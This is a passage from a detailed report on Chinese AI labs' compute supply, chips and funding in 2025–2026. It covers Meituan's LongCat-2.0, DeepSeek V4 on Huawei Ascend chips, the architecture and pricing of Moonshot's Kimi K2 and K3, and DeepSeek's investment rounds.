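| IMO-AnswerBench (competition mathematics) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

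LongCat-2.0 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on seven of the ten tests. Meituan tested LongCat-2.0 itself and took most of the rival models' scores from other companies' reports, so differences of a point or two mean little. The comparison also leaves out the other leading Chinese open models.

Independent users had been running the model on OpenRouter since late April under the name Owl Alpha, and Nugraha found that they disagreed sharply about it. One user who had put 3.6 billion tokens through it praised its ability to follow a long plan but thought it less clever than frontier models. Another said it was nowhere near GPT-5.5.

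### DeepSeek V4: training and serving

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is almost the same size as LongCat-2.0, but Shen reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips only to serve the model. Training may require tens of thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. Serving is split into many separate conversations, so a fault affects only some users.

DeepSeek had reportedly tried before to train a planned model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The technology site Tom's Hardware cites reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for serving.

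Serving V4 on Chinese chips went much better. According to the market researcher TrendForce, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips supported the model from the day it came out, whereas previously only Nvidia's chips had supported a new model that early. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model, so Huawei had several weeks to prepare.

The evidence about V4's training is less clear. AI Proem's *Part 2* reports that Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller version. An unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not establish how the official knew.

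Other groups have since used Ascend chips to train V4 further. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all of a V4 model's parameters, including more pre-training on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. Tom's Hardware reports that a Huawei-led team claims to have done post-training with about 1,000 910C chips, but objects that the team gave no running time or comparison with Nvidia. Post-training took only about 0.2% of V3's training chip-hours, so success at this stage doesn't show that the chips can handle pre-training, for which LongCat-2.0 is much better evidence.

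### What Chinese chips lack

*Memory speed* matters most in serving, because a chip must read the parameters it needs from memory to produce each token. Nvidia's B200 can read 8 terabytes a second and Huawei's Ascend 950 can read 1.4, according to Spheron (2026), a cloud computing vendor. If a model needs 70 GB of parameters for each token, the B200 can read them about 114 times a second and the Ascend 20 times. Serving many users together narrows the gap, because the chip can then use each reading of the parameters to produce a token for every user.

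Huawei is closer to Nvidia in arithmetic speed. TrendForce cites a view that the first chip in the new series, the 950PR, falls between Nvidia's H100 and H200. That seems generous, since BestHub's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape* gives it a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, two-thirds of the figure Epoch AI uses for the H800. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for serving models. The training version, the 950DT, was due in the last quarter of 2026, with memory bandwidth nearly three times the figure Spheron gives.

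*Links between chips* may now be limited more by reliability than by speed. The 950PR's links are rated at 2 terabytes a second, five times the H800's rate, but Meituan put a good deal of effort into detecting faulty links and bringing them back into use.

*Software* is harder to measure. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, so developers have to rewrite parts of them for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, looks at vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The Ascend version replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, which vary between releases. A lab can work around this, but doing so leaves its engineers less time for research.

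The last weakness is production volume. TrendForce reports that Huawei plans to make 1.6 million Ascend chips in 2026, including about 600,000 910Cs, twice as many 910Cs as in 2025. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* gives a target of about 750,000 for the 950 series and says demand may exceed it. These figures are plans, and TrendForce cites production capacity as the main bottleneck.

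Nvidia makes far more. In October 2025 Jensen Huang said the company expected to have shipped 20 million chips of its two newest generations by the end of 2026, counting the two halves of each package separately. That is about 10 million a year over two years, each at least as fast as an H100. If all 1.6 million of Huawei's chips did a fifth of an H800's work, as Meituan's did, they would equal 320,000 H800s, or about 3% of Nvidia's yearly output. Huawei's newer chips should do better, but even tripling that share would bring it to only about a tenth.

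### Nvidia chips by other routes

Chinese labs also get compute from Nvidia's chips, in amounts that are hard to add up. Legal purchases are the most visible source. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter before it stopped shipping in November 2026. At around $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 H200s. If each did as much as DeepSeek's H800s, they would match 400,000 chips of the kind Meituan used. On that assumption, one quarter of permitted sales may have added as much compute as several months of Huawei's production.

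The Chinese government caused part of the shortage itself. It reportedly discouraged purchases of the H20 and held back the first H200s, presumably to protect demand for Chinese chips. A lab could not have avoided either this policy or the American one by spending more.

Chinese companies may get more compute by renting chips abroad than by importing them. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s under their American licences, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. By the same conversion, one full allowance would match about ten clusters like Meituan's. Chinese companies can also rent chips from other owners, and those chips do not appear in any count of sales to China. The US rule of November 2026 targets such rentals.

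The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low figure would be enough for one training run like LongCat-2.0's, and the high one would rival Huawei's annual chip output. The closest thing to a count for a single lab is SemiAnalysis's belief that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, though that access could have been through a data centre abroad rather than smuggled chips.

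So the official history of the controls makes compute look scarcer than it was, but the labs still seem to have had much less than they wanted. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day trip to leading Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, in the spring of 2026, concluded that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back. The article cites an estimate that OpenAI alone had about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. If so, a lab with a tenth of China's compute would have about a tenth of OpenAI's, the low end of the range that Lin Junyang of Qwen gave in January.

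Chinese labs have a reason to stress the shortage, since it makes their results more impressive and supports the case for easing the controls. But they have also turned customers away, which costs them money.

### Shortages in serving

Z.ai had to pause sales of its programming subscription after it launched GLM-5 in February 2026. In April DeepSeek warned that it would struggle to meet demand for V4 until the second half of the year, when it expected more of Huawei's new chips, according to the South China Morning Post. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after it launched Kimi K3 in July, and in November DeepSeek limited use of its chat service.

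A service at full capacity does not prove that chips were unavailable. Demand jumps when a popular model comes out, and a careful company wouldn't rent enough chips for the busiest week of the year. A lab could also lack the money to rent more, as was plausibly the case for Z.ai in February, when it had just raised $0.6 billion and was still losing money quickly.

It is less convincing for DeepSeek in November. The company took outside investment that year. Seven months had also passed since V4's launch, so this was not a sudden rush. DeepSeek also plans its own data centre, but that will be of little use without chips. Moonshot falls in between, because its pause followed a launch that drew far more attention than usual.

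### Whether chips or money set the limit

Before October 2023, Chinese companies could still buy good Nvidia chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, which most start-ups could not afford. The main limit then was people's willingness to spend money on research with no clear return.

From late 2023 to the end of 2025, whether chips or money was the tighter limit depended on the company. Alibaba had plenty of cash, and Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was chips. Money was still the tighter limit for the start-ups Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai ended 2025 with less than nine months' cash, and could have rented more computing power if it had been able to afford it. MiniMax did so in the first half of 2026, when it more than doubled its research spending.

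The distinction matters less once many labs have money at the same time. One well-funded start-up can outbid others for rented chips, but if every lab raises billions and the supply stays the same, they mostly bid up the rent. Suppose five labs share 100,000 chips equally, and chips go to labs in proportion to what they spend. Doubling one lab's budget would raise its share from 20,000 to about 33,000. If all five doubled their budgets, each would still get 20,000, at twice the price.

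Events moved roughly in that direction in the second half of 2026. Huawei and the brief opening for the H200 increased supply, but customer demand grew too. By November, with Nvidia no longer shipping and the new rule on foreign data centres, chips were probably a tighter limit than money for the large companies and for the start-ups that had just raised billions. Smaller labs without new funding were still short of both.

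The funding in July 2026 is therefore a poor test of the acceleration claim. The earlier results are easier to interpret, because DeepSeek, Qwen and Meituan achieved them with little or no speculative capital and with worse or fewer chips than their American rivals had.

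## Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, a start-up that scaled up

Venture capitalists have funded Moonshot AI throughout, and it never had a hedge fund or an online shop to pay for its research. Its success therefore can't show that a lab can do without speculative capital. It is more useful for testing the acceleration claim, that such capital makes the race faster. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which took about as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3. A year later it released Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large as K2. Between the two launches, the company's valuation rose severalfold.

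### Training K2

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion work on each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with Nvidia's H800, the chip that DeepSeek had used:

6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took, although K2 has over 50% more parameters. At the price per FLOP that DeepSeek reported, the run would have cost $4.9 million. The wider range of chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assumed for other Chinese labs gives a cost of $3.6 million to $17 million. In November 2025, a figure of $4.6 million circulated for K2 Thinking, a later version of K2 that reasons at length before it answers, but Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said it was not official. That figure would be plausible for K2's pre-training on cheaply rented chips,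 but it is too low to include much of the research behind either model.

Part of that research went into the *optimiser*, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. After each batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each parameter separately, scaling the change by the size of that parameter's recent gradients. K2's optimiser, *Muon*, adjusts a whole table of parameters together.

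Muon keeps a running total of the recent gradients for the table. That total is a mixture of independent patterns of change, and a few are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon uses a short series of matrix multiplications to bring all the patterns to about the same strength, then moves the parameters by a small multiple of the result. If one pattern has a strength of 100 and another a strength of 1, a plain update would move the model a hundred times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves it about equally far along both. The model therefore also learns from weaker signals in the text. In Moonshot's earlier tests, Muon gave substantially better results than AdamW for the same model size and compute.

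Muon caused trouble in larger models. To decide how much weight to give an earlier token, a model multiplies two sets of numbers, a query and a key, to get a score. In a trial with 53 billion parameters, these scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, holds them to about 100. If the highest score in one part of the model reaches 400, the software multiplies the parameters that produce the queries by √(100 ÷ 400), or one half, and does the same for the keys, which brings the score back to 100. With this addition, K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error, which can force a lab to return to an earlier saved version and repeat the work.

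Moonshot also changed the design it had taken largely from DeepSeek-V3. K2 has 384 experts per layer, up from 256, but still uses eight of them for each token. In small trials, models that used the same proportion of their experts as DeepSeek-V3 needed 15% more compute to reach the same error. K2 also has half as many attention heads, the units that compare tokens, as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling the number would have lowered the error by only about 1% and added 83% to the arithmetic needed to run the model on a passage of 128,000 tokens.

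To get more out of scarce high-quality text, Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of it in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten rewritten versions.

K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus solved 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 54.6%. Moonshot compared K2 only with models that answer without reasoning at length first, so the comparison left out some of the strongest American models.

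Moonshot trained the same design further before attempting a larger one. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. By the usual formula, this nearly doubled the total compute, to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### K3's cheaper attention

K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each token. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a great deal of computation in long texts. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) to avoid this.

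Each attention head in a KDA layer keeps one table of 128 × 128 numbers, however long the text is. Every token produces a key (a kind of label), a value (the content to store) and a query (what to look up). For each token, the head does four things:

1. It fades the old contents of the table. Each row has its own rate, which depends on the token, so some rows keep information for a long time and others lose it within a few tokens.
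2. It looks up what the table already returns for the new key and removes some or all of it.
3. It stores the new value under that key.
4. It reads the table with the query to produce its output.

The second and third steps fit into one formula. Here *S* is the table after fading, *k* the key, *v* the value, and β a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to replace:

new *S* = *S* + β × *k* × (*v* − what *S* returns for *k*)

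When β is close to 1, looking up the same key right after a write returns almost exactly the new value. If the head simply added each new entry, the lookup would return a mixture of everything stored under similar keys.

A fixed-size table can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so the other 24 layers use DeepSeek's MLA, which keeps a compressed record of each token. The memory needed for one conversation can be calculated from codepointer's figures, assuming 16-bit numbers.

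| Length of text | K3 | Same model with MLA in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 27.9 GB | 107.1 GB |

KDA saves memory only in texts longer than about 2,900 tokens, but in the longest texts memory use falls to nearly a quarter. Moonshot had tested the method in a much smaller model, Kimi Linear, released in October 2025. In that model, KDA cut memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast at a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

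Using less compute to process long texts also helped with K3's reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks up to a million tokens long. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot created 51.2 million small virtual computers for the model to work in during training and testing. It also trained nine specialised versions of the model, then a single model to combine their skills. The FLOP formula for pre-training does not include the compute for any of this work.

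### Sixteen experts out of 896

Most of K3's layers have 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts process every token. K3 uses 1.8% of its selectable experts for each token, slightly less than K2's 2.1%. The selectable experts work on a version of the token compressed to half the usual width, which halves the data that chips have to send each other.

Keeping so many experts evenly busy is difficult. In a batch of 896,000 tokens, for example, each expert should receive 16,000. DeepSeek adjusts the experts' scores by a fixed amount, which works less well with nearly a thousand experts because a small amount corrects large imbalances too slowly and a large one overshoots. Moonshot instead uses the spread of scores in the latest batch to calculate the adjustment that would have given each expert 16,000 tokens, and applies it at the next step.

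### How much of the gain came from scale

In the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot says that K3's new design and better training and data methods improved "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5-fold over K2. According to arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, the figure comes from scaling-law curves, which show how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. K2's methods would presumably need about 2.5 times as much compute as K3's to reach the same error.

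The gain does not mean that K3 cost less than K2. The comparison excludes the price of chips, the cost of serving the model and the research that found the improvements. Moonshot measured the gain itself. Labs usually draw such curves mostly from smaller models, so the gain at K3's full size is less certain.

Neither the abstract nor Moonshot's launch post gives the number of tokens K3 trained on, so any estimate of its total compute depends on an assumed token count. Each trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 3.2 times as much as for K2. The table shows estimates for 15.5 trillion tokens, the number K2 used, and for 30 trillion, roughly what K2 and K2.5 used together. The cost estimates again use the chip prices and speeds that Denain and Wu assumed.

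| | K2 | K3 with 15.5 trillion tokens | K3 with 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute relative to K2 | 1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Compute K2's methods would need for the same error, relative to K2 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Cost of the run | $4–17 million | $12–54 million | $23–105 million |

In both scenarios, extra compute contributed more than the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Efficiency would have contributed more only if Moonshot had trained K3 on fewer than about 12 trillion tokens, which seems unlikely for a model this size. K3 is therefore poor evidence that clever engineering can replace computing power, and better evidence that a lab can use both. The training run was still small by American standards. Even the higher estimate, 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is less than a twentieth of the compute that Luong estimated for xAI's Grok 4, released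 a year earlier.

The cost figures could be wrong if Moonshot used other chips. A White House official accused it of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026).

According to genaiassembling, Moonshot justified scaling up in its technical report by arguing that open-weight labs had made fast progress in reinforcement learning and long reasoning while their underlying models stayed at around a trillion parameters. If that continued, it said, the labs' models would become more alike and the strongest closed models would pull further ahead. Moonshot contrasted its approach with that of DeepSeek, which had designed V4 mainly to make long texts cheaper to process. V4-Pro uses less than half as many parameters per token as K3.

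If Moonshot is right, a lab can stay competitive through efficiency for a generation or two but then has to buy much more compute to keep up. This would support the acceleration claim, and the necessity claim too if the sums kept growing. But Moonshot was looking for investors that month, so it had a reason to present scale as essential.

### Moonshot's billions

Moonshot was worth $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026). It had already released K2 and K2 Thinking by then, so it developed both as a fairly small start-up. Most public information about its later funding comes from unnamed people close to the deals.

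| Round, 2026 | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May, completed in June | $2 billion | Over $20 billion with the new money |
| July | $3.5 billion | $35 billion with the new money |
| August, reported as open | Not known | $50 billion |

Reports of the July round also give valuations of $30 billion and $31.5 billion. The $31.5 billion figure appears to be the valuation before the new money, since adding the $3.5 billion raised gives $35 billion. The $30 billion figure comes from a single source cited in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026). Moonshot had originally wanted to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion.

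Moonshot raised $5.5 billion in its May and July rounds. Including money from earlier in the year, its total for 2026 was about $7.5 billion by August. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, so Moonshot was no longer poor by 2024 standards, though American spending had also grown since then.

The latest round was to be the last before a share listing in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (5 August 2026).

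Moonshot was raising speculative capital, because investors were paying for growth that had yet to happen. Its annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in mid-June, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. Over 70% of its revenue came from developers who paid to use its models in their own software. A valuation of $35 billion is about 117 times $300 million.

As with Z.ai, a high valuation let Moonshot raise money while giving up little equity. In July it gave up about 10% of the company for $3.5 billion. Raising the same amount at December's valuation would have meant giving up about 45%.

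The July money came too late to pay for K3. Pre-training a large model takes about three months, and reinforcement learning follows, so Moonshot probably started K3 by early spring. The $2 billion round did not close until late June. Earlier funding must have paid for most of the work, though a lab that expects billions can sign contracts for chips before the money arrives. It is clearer that investors rewarded Moonshot for K3 than that they made it possible.

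The sequence therefore fits the acceleration claim but is a weak test of it. Moonshot had more money in early 2026 than in early 2025, and it trained a much larger model. But it might have built K3 just as quickly with a few hundred million dollars, since even $105 million for the final run is a small part of what it raised. Moonshot may have needed the rest for experiments and serving, as it had to pause new subscriptions within days of the launch.

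### A price close to the frontier

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model's price per output token was about one twenty-seventh that of OpenAI's o1-preview. K3 did not offer a comparable discount. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the prices of several models with the total cost of running them on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all tests |
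|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

K3 cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per output token but only 29% less for the whole set of tests. The total cost of the tests is the better guide to what a customer pays, because it reflects K3's heavy use of tokens. Output tokens account for about 80% of K3's total.

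It was also the slowest model in the comparison, at 33 tokens per second against GPT-5.6 Sol's 69. The American model Grok 4.5 cost about a quarter as much to test but was slightly less capable.

Moonshot's own tests make K3 look cheaper. arxiviq reports that K3 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A lab chooses which of its results to publish, so Taboga's figures across many tests are probably more representative. But Moonshot did acknowledge in its launch post, Kimi (2026), that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and had "a noticeable gap in user experience".

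K3's size explains only part of its price. K3 does about 2.8 times as much arithmetic per token as R1, but Moonshot charged nearly seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. A company with more demand than its chips can serve has little reason to charge less.

### How markets reacted to R1 and K3

Technology shares fell sharply around the releases of both R1 and K3. Taboga measures each fall from the close on the first day of a short window to the close on the last. The R1 window, 24 to 27 January 2025, starts several days after the model's release because investors reacted only once people had tried and analysed it. The K3 window is 15 to 17 July 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax had not yet listed their shares in January 2025.

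| | R1, January 2025 | K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's owner | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies suffered most. Taboga suggests that R1 changed investors' view of how much computing AI needs. If a lab could build a leading model for a few million dollars, companies might buy fewer chips. K3 came with no claim of low development costs. Investors saw it as one more source of near-frontier models at near-frontier prices, which was worst for rival model sellers with little other business.

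Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these falls. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares generally, and the war between the US and Iran had escalated again. Since other news could have pushed prices in either direction, Taboga does not even treat the falls as upper limits on the models' effects.

Z.ai and MiniMax had no share prices in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hit them as hard as K3 did. Both companies had also sold new shares just before the July 2026 window opened, which often pushes a price down, and MiniMax sold convertible bonds during the window. Z.ai's price was also unusually vulnerable to a fall after its enormous rise that spring. K3 probably hurt both companies, but the 35.1% and 17.1% falls are poor measures of how much.

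Press figures for July 2026 are less reliable than the study's. Gordon's figure of almost $600 billion for Nvidia's loss can't be right if the shares fell 4.6%, because Nvidia would have had to be worth $13 trillion. The figure fits the 17% fall of January 2025, when Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion, so it may come from that episode. News reports also put the fall in Z.ai's shares at 40%, more than Taboga's 35.1%, which has clearly stated start and end points.

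American labs responded to K3 with new models. A few days after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Intelligence Index. Some commentators think American labs hold back finished models until a rival catches up, though Taboga points out that no public evidence confirms this. If the labs do this, a cheaper competitor could speed up frontier releases without any new investment.

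### Cheap models and the demand for chips

Demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing after January 2025, when investors sold the company's shares fearing that cheap models would reduce that demand. Nvidia's revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If each token needed a tenth of the computing but people used 50 times as many tokens, total computing would rise fivefold.

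Weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose about 110-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Closed models from the four largest American labs lost most of their share of that traffic, but their weekly total still grew from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. So cheap Chinese models mostly added to AI use on the site.

Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence of how much people use AI. Cloud companies and labs buy chips years ahead of the revenue they hope to earn from them, partly with investors' money, so the $82 billion also reflects their expectations. Demand might have grown even faster without cheap models. But the simplest fear, that efficient Chinese labs would make the chip boom collapse, had not come true by April 2026.

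The figures end three months before K3 came out, but K3 seems even less likely than R1 to reduce demand. Its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so storing them alone takes 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips.

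## DeepSeek's turn to outside investors in 2026

DeepSeek, the lab that people cite most often as proof that a little money is enough, had taken no outside investment until it raised about $23 billion in two rounds, which closed in June and October 2026. Moonshot also raised billions that year, but it had always relied on investors' money.

### The June round

DeepSeek's first round raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The Information, a technology news site, reported the closing in mid-June, while Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* puts it in late May. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, translated a Chinese article that lists the main investors.

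| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a maker of batteries | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |
| Others (the remainder) | about 5 |

Liang supplied 40% of the round from a fortune that began with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had financed DeepSeek until then, so outsiders supplied only about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). His contribution was about 18% of his wealth, which Bloomberg had put at $16.7 billion before the round (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

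The terms kept Liang in charge. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors put their money into a partnership he controls, and that they cannot sell for five years. Ordinary investors reportedly have no voting rights, except for the state fund. ChainCatcher, a weaker source, reports that DeepSeek kept a list of approved funds, accepted only yuan and at first wanted at least 5 billion from each investor. Three of the named investors put in 3 billion each, so DeepSeek relaxed the minimum if there was one.

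News of DeepSeek's talks with investors broke on 17 April. According to the earliest reports, it was raising only $300 million at a valuation of just over $10 billion. Zhou writes in *千亿估值之上 “大模型五强”直面商业大考* that the reported valuation rose fivefold in less than a month, and quotes someone offering 500,000 yuan for an introduction to the company. The early figures came from rumour and may have been wrong. DeepSeek's final valuation was 367.5 billion yuan ($54.3 billion) before the new money.

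### The October round

DeepSeek started talks about a second round within weeks. In July, The Information reported a target of 50 billion yuan, while Bloomberg's sources said at least 10 billion. Then a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in the first round spread online, and DeepSeek told prospective backers that it was suspending the deal. Fan and Li's unnamed sources say it did so partly because Liang was frustrated over the leak.

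Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, according to Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site that published it. Much of what outsiders know about Liang's plans comes from it. His reported anger suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine, but any single sentence could be mistaken or invented.

After the talks resumed, DeepSeek raised its target to 80 billion yuan and then to about 100 billion (China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) uses company registration records, which are firmer evidence of the result, to put DeepSeek's value at 615.5 billion yuan including the new money. The records do not include the amount raised, which earlier reports put at 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about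 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, so the new shares are about 17% of the company. This is consistent with the reported amount, which is also about 17% of the valuation.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) |
| Value before the new money | 367.5 billion yuan ($54 billion) | 510 billion yuan ($76 billion) |
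| Value with the new money | 417.5 billion yuan ($62 billion) | 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) |
| Share of the company sold | 12% | 17% |
| Annualised revenue at about that time | $0.4–0.5 billion (July) | $1 billion (September) |
| Value before the new money ÷ annualised revenue | 109–136 | 76 |

The June value including the new money is the sum of the two figures above it. A source in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put it slightly lower, at about 400 billion yuan. If Liang bought nothing in October, outsiders now own about 23% of DeepSeek.

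Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, each supplying 10 billion yuan, or about 9.6% of the October round. Monolith, an investment firm, supplied 7.2%. The phone maker Vivo, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and Meituan, which makes LongCat, also took part, as did several venture capital firms. Some of DeepSeek's new capital therefore came from the profits of other Chinese companies. Tencent's investment in the October round was only about a sixth of its net profit for one quarter.

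### State money

Before the June round closed, people expected China's national chip fund to lead it, but Liang led it himself. The state AI fund invested 1 billion yuan, only 2% of the total.

State-backed companies played a much larger part in October. China Mobile and an entity under the broker Citic Securities each supplied about 8 billion yuan, or 7.7% of the funding, and China Telecom also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* counts some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Together, China Mobile and the Citic entity invested 16 times as much as the state AI fund did in June, though some of Citic's money may belong to its clients.

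In the leaked transcript, as translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, Liang says that DeepSeek has to survive as a company because "the government won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets this as a promise to investors to manage their money carefully. Liang's remark poorly predicted where the October money would come from.

Besides national self-reliance, these investors may have commercial reasons for investing, since China Mobile and China Telecom both sell cloud computing. Outsiders can't tell from a list of shareholders which motive mattered more, so it isn't clear how much of this money would disappear if investors in general lost faith in AI.

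### What DeepSeek plans to buy

DeepSeek has not said publicly what the money is for. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cites a report that it would go toward model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment.

Recruitment can explain only a small part of the sum. In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 jobs, which matches Patel and colleagues' early 2025 estimate of its entire staff. Even at $200,000 each, 150 people would cost $30 million a year. The rounds may also help with pay, because shares are worth more to employees when they have a known price.

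Larger models would cost far more to train. An analyst quoted in the Global Times article believes DeepSeek is already training models with over 2 trillion parameters and expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027. V4-Pro uses about 3% of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. If a model with 5 to 8 trillion parameters used the same share, it would need three to five times as much computation per token as V4-Pro, and DeepSeek would probably train it on more tokens as well.

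DeepSeek wants its own data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with plenty of power and a cool climate. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) found job advertisements for the site on 15 April, two days before news of the funding talks broke. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the site would draw about one gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed these details or the reported plan to fill the site with Huawei's chips.

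If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt could power 500,000 to 1 million of them. Huawei's 2026 target for the 950 series was about 750,000 chips. DeepSeek would need a large part of a year's production, and other buyers want the same chips.

According to the leaked transcript quoted by 虎嗅网, Liang hoped to spend all the money within half a year, if possible. The data centre can't open until well after that. The first round's 50 billion yuan is equal to over 40% of what the whole Alibaba group spent on equipment and buildings in the half-year to September. Some of it could go on rented computing and deposits for chips. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't check whether it has kept to that pace.

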